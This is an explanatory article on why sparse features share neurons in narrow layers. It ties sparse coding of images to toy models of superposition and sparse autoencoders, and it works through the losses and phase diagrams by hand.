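# Why sparse features share neurons in layers that have fewer neurons than features

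## Features, neurons and the two meanings of sparsity

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Trained networks would be much easier to study if every neuron were active for only one thing, with one neuron for dog snouts and another for the colour red. Some neurons in image classifiers come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

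Sparsity, loosely the condition that only a few out of many things are present or active at once, has been used to explain both why units respond to one feature and why they respond to several. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained units to reconstruct patches of photographs under a penalty on spread-out activity. Most units came to match one edge-like pattern each, and Olshausen and Field credited this to sparsity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks whose hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were features to store, and found that sparser features led to more sharing of dimensions. Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we specify what is sparse in each case and how the number of neurons compares with the number of features.

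### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that varies on its own and is useful to the network's task, such as whether a photograph contains a cat. This definition is not settled. Elhage and colleagues treat "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture, but they offer three working definitions and commit to none. The one they had in mind while writing, which they admit is slightly circular, makes a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead defines features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Toy models avoid the problem of definition because the experimenter makes up the data, and each coordinate of the synthetic input is one feature by construction. Writers on sparse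 coding tend to use "causes" to mean much the same thing as features, and statisticians tend to use "latent variables". Below, n is the number of features and m the number of neurons (or, more generally, dimensions) in a layer.

The m activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. A feature has a direction in that space if its presence moves the point along a fixed line, further when the feature is stronger. In a layer of two neurons, a feature with direction (1, 0) moves only neuron 1, and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) moves both. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction wᵢ, the whole layer is a sum:

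h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The assumption that features work like this is called the linear representation hypothesis. It probably does not hold for every feature. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite work in which days and months lie on circles in a plane, but they note that the interpretation of those circles is disputed.

Whether it makes sense to talk about single neurons depends on the layer. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If someone multiplied every embedding by a random invertible matrix and undid the multiplication in the next layer's weights, the network would compute exactly the same function with entirely different coordinates, so no coordinate of an embedding is special. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest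 unchanged, removes this freedom to change coordinates because it acts on each coordinate separately. A layer whose axes differ in this way from other directions has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a layer.

A training penalty can also favor the axes. The points (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) are about equally far from zero, but a penalty on the sum of absolute activations is 1 for (1, 0) and about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71). A penalty on the sum of squares is about 1 for both, so it doesn't favor the axes.

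A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. For example, one neuron in a vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee this.

### Sparse features and sparse activity

Feature sparsity means that each feature is absent from most inputs. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The usual measure is the activation probability p, the chance that a given feature is present. Elhage and colleagues write S for the chance that it is absent, so S = 1 − p. Despite its name, p describes the input and does not depend on the network.

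Activation sparsity means that few neurons in a layer are active on any one input. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define the sparseness of a code as the average fraction of neurons that are strongly active at any one time. Olshausen and Field used both kinds of sparsity. They conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, so that a few descriptors out of a large set suffice for any one image, and they also penalized the activity of their units. The toy networks of 2022 have sparse data but no activity penalty. Their loss measures only how badly the network reconstructs its input.

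Sparse features do not by themselves make neuron activity sparse. Suppose every photograph in a collection shows exactly one of four things, each equally often, and compare a layer of two neurons with a layer of four.

| Photograph shows | Two-neuron layer | Four-neuron layer |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| car | (3, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| tree | (2, 3) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| bridge | (1, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

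The data are the same in both columns, with p = 1/4 for every feature. In the four-neuron layer, each photograph activates one of the four neurons. In the two-neuron layer, every photograph activates both neurons, and both are polysemantic, but the ratio of their activations still identifies the photograph.

Sparse activity does not make neurons monosemantic when a layer has fewer neurons than features. For example, a penalty on activity could lead the two-neuron layer to represent a cat as (1, 0), a car as (2, 0), a tree as (0, 1) and a bridge as (0, 2). Only one neuron is then active at a time, but each still responds to two things, and a cat at double strength produces the same activity as a car.

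The two kinds of sparsity can differ widely at more realistic sizes. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each present on one input in a thousand, so that about ten are present at once. If each feature's direction involves a random fifth of the neurons, the probability that a given neuron is involved in none of the features present is (1 − 0.0002)^10,000, or about 0.14. So about 86% of the neurons are active on a typical input, even though each feature is very sparse.

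Activation sparsity is also ambiguous, which matters when comparing experiments. Foldiak and Endres distinguish population sparseness, measured across all neurons for one input, from lifetime sparseness, measured for one neuron across all inputs. They show that the two can differ using a code whose units all have identical activity. If the units fire rarely, each appears highly selective over its lifetime, but the entire layer fires whenever one unit does. The probability p is a lifetime measure, applied to features instead of neurons.

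### What counting settles, and what it leaves open

If a layer has more features to represent than neurons, one neuron per feature is impossible. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call this the pigeonhole principle, and their illustration uses three colours and two neurons. Red could have the direction (1, 0) and blue the direction (0, 1), which leaves nothing for green. The layer then has these options:

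- It can drop green, so that no shade of green has a representation.
- It can merge green with blue on one axis, so that later layers receive only the sum of the two.
- It can overlap all three, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others.

Overlap has a price. The natural way to read the strength of feature i is to take the dot product of the layer's activations with wᵢ, and the result has two parts:

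wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions are not at right angles to wᵢ. In the colour example, every pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. Pure green therefore gives a reading of −0.5 for red, which a ReLU changes to the correct value, zero. When red and green are both at full strength, the reading for each is only 0.5.

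The problem is worse when all three colours are present, because different sets of strengths can then land on the same point of the plane. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) share a point, so no later layer can separate them. Feature sparsity makes the overlapping code usable because, if at most two colours are ever present, each point corresponds to only one set of strengths.

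Whether a layer drops some features or makes them share neurons depends on how often the features are present, not just on how many features and neurons there are. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with one neuron and two independent on-or-off features, each present with probability p. If the neuron stores one feature exactly and the decoder always guesses that the other is absent, the expected squared error is p. The features can instead share the neuron, with one pushing it to +1, the other pushing it to −1, and a pair of ReLUs reading the positive and negative sides. This fails only when both features are present and cancel, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. Dropping is better above p = 1/2, or above p = 1/3 if the decoder guesses the dropped feature's average value.

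Superposition, the overlapping option, means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) test for it with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's direction, meaning that the two are not at right angles, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a fixed tolerance. The second condition rules out the merged code, in which the directions overlap completely and the features' separate values are lost.

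Prieto and colleagues also object to treating interference purely as error. They trained networks to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so the overlap between their directions helps the network rebuild both. The simpler view of interference as noise suits features that are sparse and nearly independent.

The word "complete" has different meanings in different papers. In sparse coding, an overcomplete code has more units than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field's follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), counts only the input's effective dimensions, which can be fewer than its pixels. Zhou and Klindt's *Complete or Sparse* (2026) instead calls a layer undercomplete when the correct labels depend on more independent combinations of latent variables than the layer has neurons.

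A layer of 200 units that reads image patches with 100 effective dimensions is overcomplete by the 1997 definition. If 1,000 separate causes matter for the task, the same layer is undercomplete by Zhou and Klindt's definition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the set of feature directions overcomplete when there are more directions than neurons, so an undercomplete layer can hold an overcomplete set of directions. Therefore, even if sparse coding "works in overcomplete layers", those layers may have fewer units than causes.

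### Mixed neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for all its features. In a layer with two neurons and two features, each neuron is monosemantic if the features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons polysemantic, because each now responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so their dot product is zero and the features don't interfere. Projecting the layer's activations onto either direction gives the exact strength of its feature, however often the two features occur together. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while superposition depends on the angles between features, which a rotation doesn't change.

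Such rotations can lose information when the neurons have an activation function such as a ReLU. When both features have strength 1, the two rotated neurons have activations (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. When only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the values before the ReLU are (−1.41, 1.41), and the ReLU turns these into (0, 1.41) as well. The rotated code therefore gives the same activations for two inputs that the original code kept apart. This is a reason for features to line up with ReLU neurons, but not a decisive one, because a large enough positive bias would keep both neurons above zero, where the ReLU has no effect, and the rotation would again lose no information.

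Rotation is one of several ways to get mixed neurons without overlap. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as the observation and superposition as one explanation of it, and lists features that the network represents non-linearly among the alternatives. Bereska and Gavves add that noise during training, such as dropout (the random silencing of neurons), can encourage a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons, which then also carry parts of other features.

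If a layer of m neurons stores more than m features in superposition, at least one neuron must be polysemantic, because each feature has to change the activation of at least one neuron. The other neurons may still be monosemantic. A word embedding can hold features in superposition without any polysemantic neurons, because it has no neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from each of these sources. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text is consistent with a crowded layer, but it could have another source, so showing that the layer is crowded requires separate evidence about how many features it holds and how their directions overlap.

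## Sparse coding of images, where units come to match causes

In 1990 Peter Földiák trained a network of 16 units on artificial images made of lines. Each image was a grid of 8 × 8 pixels showing some combination of 16 possible lines, 8 horizontal and 8 vertical. Each line appeared independently with probability 1/8, so images contained two lines on average (伊達 2007, *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)*, Japanese lecture notes on Földiák's paper).

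The network learned by three rules, which *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) later summarized. The connections from pixels to units are Hebbian, so a connection grows when its pixel and unit are active together. Each unit has a threshold that rises when the unit is active more often than a target rate r and falls when it is active less often. The units also inhibit one another through anti-Hebbian connections. The inhibition between two units grows if they are active together more often than r², the rate expected if they were independent, and weakens if less often.

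These rules lead each unit to detect a single line. The pixels of a line always light up together, so a unit that responds to part of a line soon responds to all of it. If two units learn the same line, they are active together too often, and the inhibition between them grows until one stops responding. That unit's threshold then drops, and the unit begins to respond to another line. The thresholds alone keep activity sparse, without any explicit penalty on activity.

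In his other test, Földiák presented 16 units with images of 82 characters from a computer font, one at a time, each as often as it occurs in an English text. According to 伊達, the units ended up with only 48 distinct codes, and k, B, R and F all produced the same one. There were enough codes for every character, since 16 on-or-off units have 65,536 possible patterns. Merging characters lost little information (4.22 of the original 4.34 bits remained), which suggests that most of the merged characters were rare. No character activated more than four units, and common characters tended to activate fewer than rare ones.

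### A single objective for activities and weights

Olshausen and Field replaced separate rules of this kind with a single quantity to minimize:

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here I is a patch of an image, aᵢ is the activity of unit i (which can be negative), and φᵢ is the unit's basis function, a small picture that the unit adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. The first sum runs over pixels and measures the squared reconstruction error. The second runs over units and penalizes activity in each one. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S(x) and got similar results with all three.

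Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the basis functions held fixed, find the activities that minimize E for each patch.
2. With the activities held fixed, change each basis function slightly to reduce the remaining error. Each φᵢ moves in the direction of the error multiplied by aᵢ, averaged over many patches.

The reconstruction depends only on the product of the activities and the basis functions, so shrinking the activities while enlarging the functions to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the size of each function so that every unit's activity had the same variance.

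They trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. Before training, they filtered the photographs to stop coarse patterns from dominating the error and to remove the finest detail. The functions settled after about 400,000 patches. Most were localized (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented like an edge or a bar, and selective for a narrow range of spatial scales. Simple cells, a class of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to similar patterns.

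The penalty matters for this result. Principal components analysis also finds functions for rebuilding the patches, but its functions are directions of greatest variance that are at right angles to each other. They extend across the whole patch, and most look nothing like the patterns that simple cells prefer.

The true causes of photographs are unknown, so Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images. They built the images from single pixels, gratings (regular stripes), or overlapping edge-like functions, with only a few components active in each image. The method recovered the components in all three tests, including the overlapping ones.

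### Why a unit comes to match one cause

A penalty on the sum of absolute activities favours representing a cause with one unit, because spreading the cause over several units increases the penalty. Suppose an image can contain two causes at right angles, each present independently with probability p and strength 1. Two dictionaries (sets of basis functions) can both rebuild every such image exactly. The aligned dictionary has one function per cause, and the rotated dictionary turns both functions by 45 degrees.

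| Causes present | Cost with aligned functions | Cost with rotated functions |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1 | 1.41 |
| both | 2 | 1.41 |

The penalty on activity is lower for the aligned dictionary when one cause is present and lower for the rotated dictionary when both are. The average penalty is 2p for the aligned dictionary and 1.41 × (2p − p²) for the rotated one. At p = 0.1, these are 0.20 and 0.27. The aligned dictionary has the lower average whenever p is below about 0.59, so the penalty favours one unit per cause only if the causes are sparse enough.

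Even when there are enough units, they need a penalty or some other constraint to match the features. Harpur (1997) trained a four-unit network, which also infers its activities by minimizing reconstruction error, on 16-dimensional inputs that were each a mixture of four random features. When activities could be negative, the network settled on weights that bore no recognizable relation to the features, because any four directions that span the same space can rebuild the inputs perfectly. The weights came close to the true features when Harpur required activities to be zero or more.

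The way the network computes its activities also separates the units. In Olshausen and Field's model, each activity changes step by step until it settles, according to:

change in aᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

The input bᵢ is the dot product of the image with φᵢ, Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of φᵢ with φⱼ, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. The middle term makes active units inhibit others in proportion to how much their functions overlap. In *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, Olshausen presents this as a possible neural circuit with excitation from the image, local inhibition between units, and a threshold.

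For example, suppose two functions of length 1, φ₁ and φ₂, have a dot product of 0.8, the image is φ₁, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of absolute activities. The inputs to the units are 1 and 0.8, so both would be strongly active if they responded to the image directly. After inference, unit 1 has an activity of 0.9 and subtracts 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from the input to unit 2. That leaves 0.08, which is less than the penalty's slope of 0.1, so unit 2 stays at zero.

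This effect is called explaining away, because a unit that accounts for part of the image removes the evidence for other units that could have accounted for it. Iterative inference subtracts the overlaps Cᵢⱼ, which would otherwise cause interference, before it converges. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* explains that only the functions needed for a given image remain active, so the activities are not a linear function of the image even though the reconstruction is a plain sum.

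Sparse activity alone does not give units meaning. Földiák describes a code that assigns each item a random subset of units. Such a code can be as sparse as one whose units stand for properties of the item, but its units mean nothing, and similar items do not get similar codes. Olshausen and Field's objective works against such codes because the activities must also rebuild the image as a weighted sum of basis functions. If a line appears in many images, a basis function for that line reduces the error in all of them.

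### Counting units against causes

In the successful synthetic tests of sparse coding, there are at least as many units as causes because the experimenter chooses both numbers. These tests therefore don't show that sparse coding always has at least as many units as causes, which would be one explanation for why the units match the causes. Four tests show that the number of input dimensions is a separate matter.

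| Test | Input dimensions | Causes | Units | Causes that got a unit of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Földiák's lines | 64 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Harpur's lines | 64 | 16 | 16 to 64 | 16 |
| Harpur's shapes | 36 | 48 | 64 | 48 |
| Lewicki and Sejnowski's mixtures | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | all |

In the shapes test, each image was the sum of a square, a cross and a diagonal line, each in one of 16 positions on a 6 × 6 grid. That makes 48 causes, more than the 36 pixels. Harpur found that 48 of the 64 units each learned one shape in one position and that the other 16 stayed inactive. The network had no sparsity penalty in this test, only the rule against negative activities. Harpur points out that 36 units with one pixel each would also have rebuilt every image perfectly, so the result depended partly on how learning proceeded from its starting point.

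Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, mixed three or four sources into two dimensions. Their probabilistic version of sparse coding in effect penalizes the sum of absolute activities. The learned directions matched the true ones in every case. However, with two input dimensions, this penalty leaves at most two units active for each data point. The model therefore cannot recover the strengths of three sources active at once, even if all its directions are right. Lewicki and Sejnowski accept this limit because mixing sources into fewer dimensions loses information.

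For photographs, the number of units can be compared only with the number of input dimensions, not with the number of causes. The 192 functions of 1996 were fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, although filtering had removed some of the patch's effective dimensions. Olshausen also shows a set of 200 functions for patches of 12 × 12 pixels, or about 1.4 functions per pixel. In the brain, Földiák notes, the primary visual cortex has about a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres.

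The number of causes in a photograph depends on how finely we divide them. If an edge can be centred on any of 256 pixels, at 12 orientations and 3 scales, there are 9,216 possible edges in a patch, far more than the 192 units in Olshausen and Field's dictionary. Its units still seem to have single meanings, because the edges that share a unit have similar positions and orientations. The dictionary also left out part of each image, with an average squared error of 10% of the image variance.

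The natural-image results show that a limited set of units can divide up a continuous range of edges so that each unit's share looks sensible, not that sparse coding had a unit for every cause. Such a division may not carry over to features such as academic citations and Korean text, which have no obvious neighbours to share a unit with.

Having too many units can also keep them from matching individual causes. Harpur explains that the sparsest code represents each image with a single active unit, so a strong penalty and enough units would produce units that represent combinations of causes. The line test has 16 causes but 65,026 distinct images, which leaves a wide range of suitable network sizes. Even without a penalty, when Harpur gave the network more than 16 units, some of the extra units learned combinations of lines and others stayed close to their random starting weights.

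### Dictionaries with too few units

Harpur also ran the line test with fewer than 16 units, down to 8. Each unit typically still represented one line, but its weights also contained traces of the lines that had no unit of their own, usually at less than half strength, and the network could not properly rebuild those lines.

In a sparse coding model with fewer units than features, two features cannot share a unit by having one use positive activity and the other negative, because there are no ReLUs after the unit to separate them. Sparse coding reconstructs its input as a weighted sum, so with m units all its reconstructions lie in an m-dimensional space. If more than m features have independent directions, the model cannot reconstruct some combinations of them exactly, whatever the activities are. Training can only change which m-dimensional space the model keeps, and keeping the directions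 with the most variance reduces the error most.

Recent work on sparse autoencoders examines the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a one-layer network, usually wide, that rebuilds another network's activations from a few active units, called latents. Unlike Olshausen and Field's model, it computes them in a single step instead of by iterative inference. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer latents than features tends to mix correlated features into the same latent, an effect they call feature hedging.

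The smallest case has one latent and two features whose directions, f₁ and f₂, are at right angles. Suppose feature 1 appears alone with probability 0.3, both features appear together with probability 0.1, and feature 2 never appears alone. A latent that represents only feature 1 reconstructs it perfectly but misses feature 2 whenever it appears, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent uses the same direction for reading and rebuilding, and there is no bias, the best direction is the first principal component of the data, about f₁ + 0.3f₂, which lowers the error to about 0.07. This mixed latent is less accurate when feature 1 appears alone, but its average error is lower because it is more accurate when both features appear.

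Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent autoencoders on two such features under four conditions:

| Relation between features | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | the same mixture with a weak sparsity penalty, feature 1 only with a strong one |
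| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

A simplified calculation accounts for most of this pattern. The autoencoder adds a fixed bias to every reconstruction. If the latent is active exactly when feature 1 is present, the squared error is smallest when the reconstruction contains the average amount of feature 2 for each case, feature 1 present or absent. The bias supplies the average for when feature 1 is absent, and the latent supplies the difference between the two averages. For independent features the averages are equal, so the latent contains none of feature 2. In that condition, Chanin and colleagues found feature 2 in the bias, at a strength of 0.2.

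Harpur's network has no such bias in its reconstruction. This probably explains why its units picked up traces of missing lines even though the lines were independent.

A stronger sparsity penalty removes the mixture only for positively correlated features. With these features, a latent that includes some of feature 2 also activates when feature 2 appears alone, and the penalty discourages that extra activity. If feature 2 never appears alone, or if the latent contains a negative amount of it, mixing adds no activity to penalize. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second latent, it learned both correlated features correctly.

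The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly in autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They added 64 latents to each trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. An old latent that had absorbed part of a missing feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The shift was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

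Even when there are enough units, they can mix features if too few are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made synthetic data from 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features present on average. They trained autoencoders with 50 latents and directly set how many could be active on average. With 11 active, the latents matched the true features exactly. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures. With 5, every latent was a mixture.

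The trained autoencoder mixed features at a limit of 5 active latents because mixing lowered its error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder from the true features with the same limit, and its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. When only 5 latents can describe an input that contains 11 features, each active latent reduces the error more if it also carries parts of the features that often occur with its own. This mixing again depends on correlation between features. In a smaller test with five features, a limit slightly below the true number caused no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

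Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also combined the two problems by training autoencoders with 25 latents on the 50 features. The latents mainly tracked the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 were present on average. They mixed features least when the limit on active latents was close to 7.6, but even then they contained traces of the rarer features, so adjusting the sparsity did not make up for having too few latents.

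## A narrow linear layer that must store more features than it has dimensions

Sparse coding has no ReLUs after its units, so two features cannot share a unit by pushing it in opposite directions. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues adds a ReLU to each output, which is enough to let features share a dimension.

The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is absent, with value zero, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

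h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. Output i is therefore the dot product of h with wᵢ plus a bias bᵢ, passed through the ReLU. Training minimizes the average over inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. Importance stands in for usefulness to a task. A detector for floppy ears, for instance, matters a lot to a network that must tell dog breeds apart. In the basic version, the features are independent.

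### The same network without the ReLU

As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues use the same network with the ReLU removed. If the features are independent and the biases are set as well as possible, its loss is the variance of a single feature multiplied by

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as features get directions of length 1. Elhage and colleagues call this reduction the feature benefit. The second sum is interference. The probability p affects only the variance that multiplies both sums, so making features rarer reduces the benefit and the interference in the same proportion. The best W is therefore the same at every level of sparsity.

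Without an activation function, the network can do no better than principal components analysis with each feature's variance weighted by its importance. When the features are independent and equally frequent, the first m components are the m most important features, so the best W keeps those and drops the rest. The biases supply the average value of each dropped feature.

If all features are equally important, overlapping directions can match this solution but cannot beat it. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short proof. The matrix WᵀW has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue λ lowers the loss by 2λ − λ² times the variance of one feature. Since 2λ − λ² is at most 1, the loss falls by at most m times that variance, which m dedicated dimensions already achieve.

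The tie shows up in training. In a LessWrong post, Linda and Phil describe linear autoencoders that compressed three to five features into two dimensions, with one feature present at a time. Under squared error, the arrangement of the directions varied from run to run with no clear pattern, while a fourth-power error gave consistent arrangements. They conclude that squared error is a poor loss for toy models of superposition. But their argument concerns linear readouts, and squared error does favour overlap once each output has a ReLU.

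Giving the decoder its own weights doesn't help a linear network much either. When the two on-or-off features in Shi and colleagues' example share a neuron, the best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the explained share approaches 100% as p approaches zero.

### Two features in one dimension

The effect of the ReLU is easiest to see with two equally important features and one hidden dimension. The losses below were calculated from the model's definition, not taken from Elhage and colleagues' paper.

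One option is to dedicate the dimension to feature 1, with W = (1, 0). The network then reconstructs feature 1 exactly. Its best output for feature 2 is always the average, p/2, which gives an expected squared error equal to the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives the same rule for any distribution of strengths: a feature without a direction adds its variance to the expected squared error.

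The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only feature 1 is present, at strength 0.8, the values before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU changes the second to zero, so both outputs are correct. If feature 2 is also present, at strength 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. Whenever both features are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The two squared errors therefore add up to twice the square of the smaller strength, which averages 1/3. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

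| p | Loss when one feature has the dimension | Loss when the features share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The limit was 1/3 for the on-or-off features discussed earlier. It is higher for graded strengths because a collision lowers each reading by only the smaller of the two strengths, whereas two on-or-off features cancel completely.

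Without the ReLU, W = (1, −1) would have a loss of 2(p/3 − p²/4), twice the loss from dropping a feature, because each output would contain the other feature whenever that feature was present, even when it was the only feature present. Shortening both directions to length 0.71 lowers the loss to that of dropping a feature, but no lower.

Unequal importance makes sharing less attractive. If feature 2 has importance I, at most 1, and feature 1 has importance 1, dropping feature 2 costs I(p/3 − p²/4) and sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing wins when

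p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

With I = 0.1, the limit falls from 0.57 to 0.16, because dropping the minor feature now adds little to the loss, while a collision still damages the major one.

### Why sparsity helps only with the ReLU

Elhage and colleagues explain the general case by grouping inputs according to how many features are present:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ is the expected error on inputs with k features present, summed over every choice of those k features. When p is small enough, L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀, the error on an empty input, only penalizes positive biases. L₁ is easiest to read when the one feature present has strength 1:

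Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This is the linear formula with a ReLU around each reading. A negative dot product between two directions now adds no loss when one of the two features is absent, because the ReLU removes the negative interference from the absent feature's output. Interference between features with opposed directions first adds to the loss in L₂, whose weight is proportional to p² when p is small. The benefit of storing another feature is roughly proportional to p. Halving p therefore halves that benefit but divides the loss from this interference by four, whereas in the linear network both would halve.

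L₁ dominates only when np, not just p, is small. With 20 features and p = 0.1, about 61% of inputs contain two or more features. Sharing can still work well because the error in one feature depends on whether the features that overlap with it are present, not on how many are present in total. If a layer arranges features in opposite pairs, with the pairs at right angles to each other, each equally important pair adds p²/3 to the expected loss regardless of how many other pairs there are. Elhage and colleagues observe that trained networks often have this kind of structure, in which each feature overlaps with only a few others.

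Sharing through negative interference alone works for at most 2m features in m dimensions, because that is the most directions that can fit without any two having a positive dot product. A set of m opposite pairs reaches this limit. Any further feature must have a positive dot product with some other feature, so it will produce a false reading of that other feature even when it is present alone. A negative bias can remove small false readings, but it also reduces the readings of features that are present.

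Overlap can also be worthwhile with functions other than the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replace the ReLU with the k-th power for an odd k, such as the cube, and use features whose strengths are symmetric around zero. They prove that when k is at least 3, there are enough features, and p is below about m⁻ᵏ, the best network lowers the loss by order pmᵏ. Without overlap, the reduction is only of order pm.

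### Phase diagrams for two and three features

To find out what training does, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They varied p from 1 down to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, keeping the first feature's importance at 1. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the second feature has no direction, shares the dimension with the first, or has the dimension to itself.

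They compared this diagram with a theoretical one, which takes the best of three fixed sets of weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), at each setting. Both diagrams show that features share the dimension only when they are sparse enough, and that the sparsity needed depends on their relative importance. The calculation above gives these limits:

| Importance of feature 2 | Sharing wins below p = | Feature that has the dimension above that |
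|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | feature 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | feature 1 |
| 1 | 0.57 | either |
| 2 | 0.44 | feature 2 |
| 10 | 0.16 | feature 2 |

Elhage and colleagues made a second pair of diagrams for three features in two dimensions. Their theoretical candidates either drop one feature or store two as an opposite pair and give the third its own dimension. They did not include the triangle, with all three directions 120 degrees apart, although they describe it elsewhere as the best arrangement for three equal features. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the same method as above gives a loss of 3p²/8 + p³/8 for the triangle and a slightly lower loss of p²/3 for a pair plus a dedicated dimension. Each collision in the triangle causes less error, but three pairs of features can collide instead of one.

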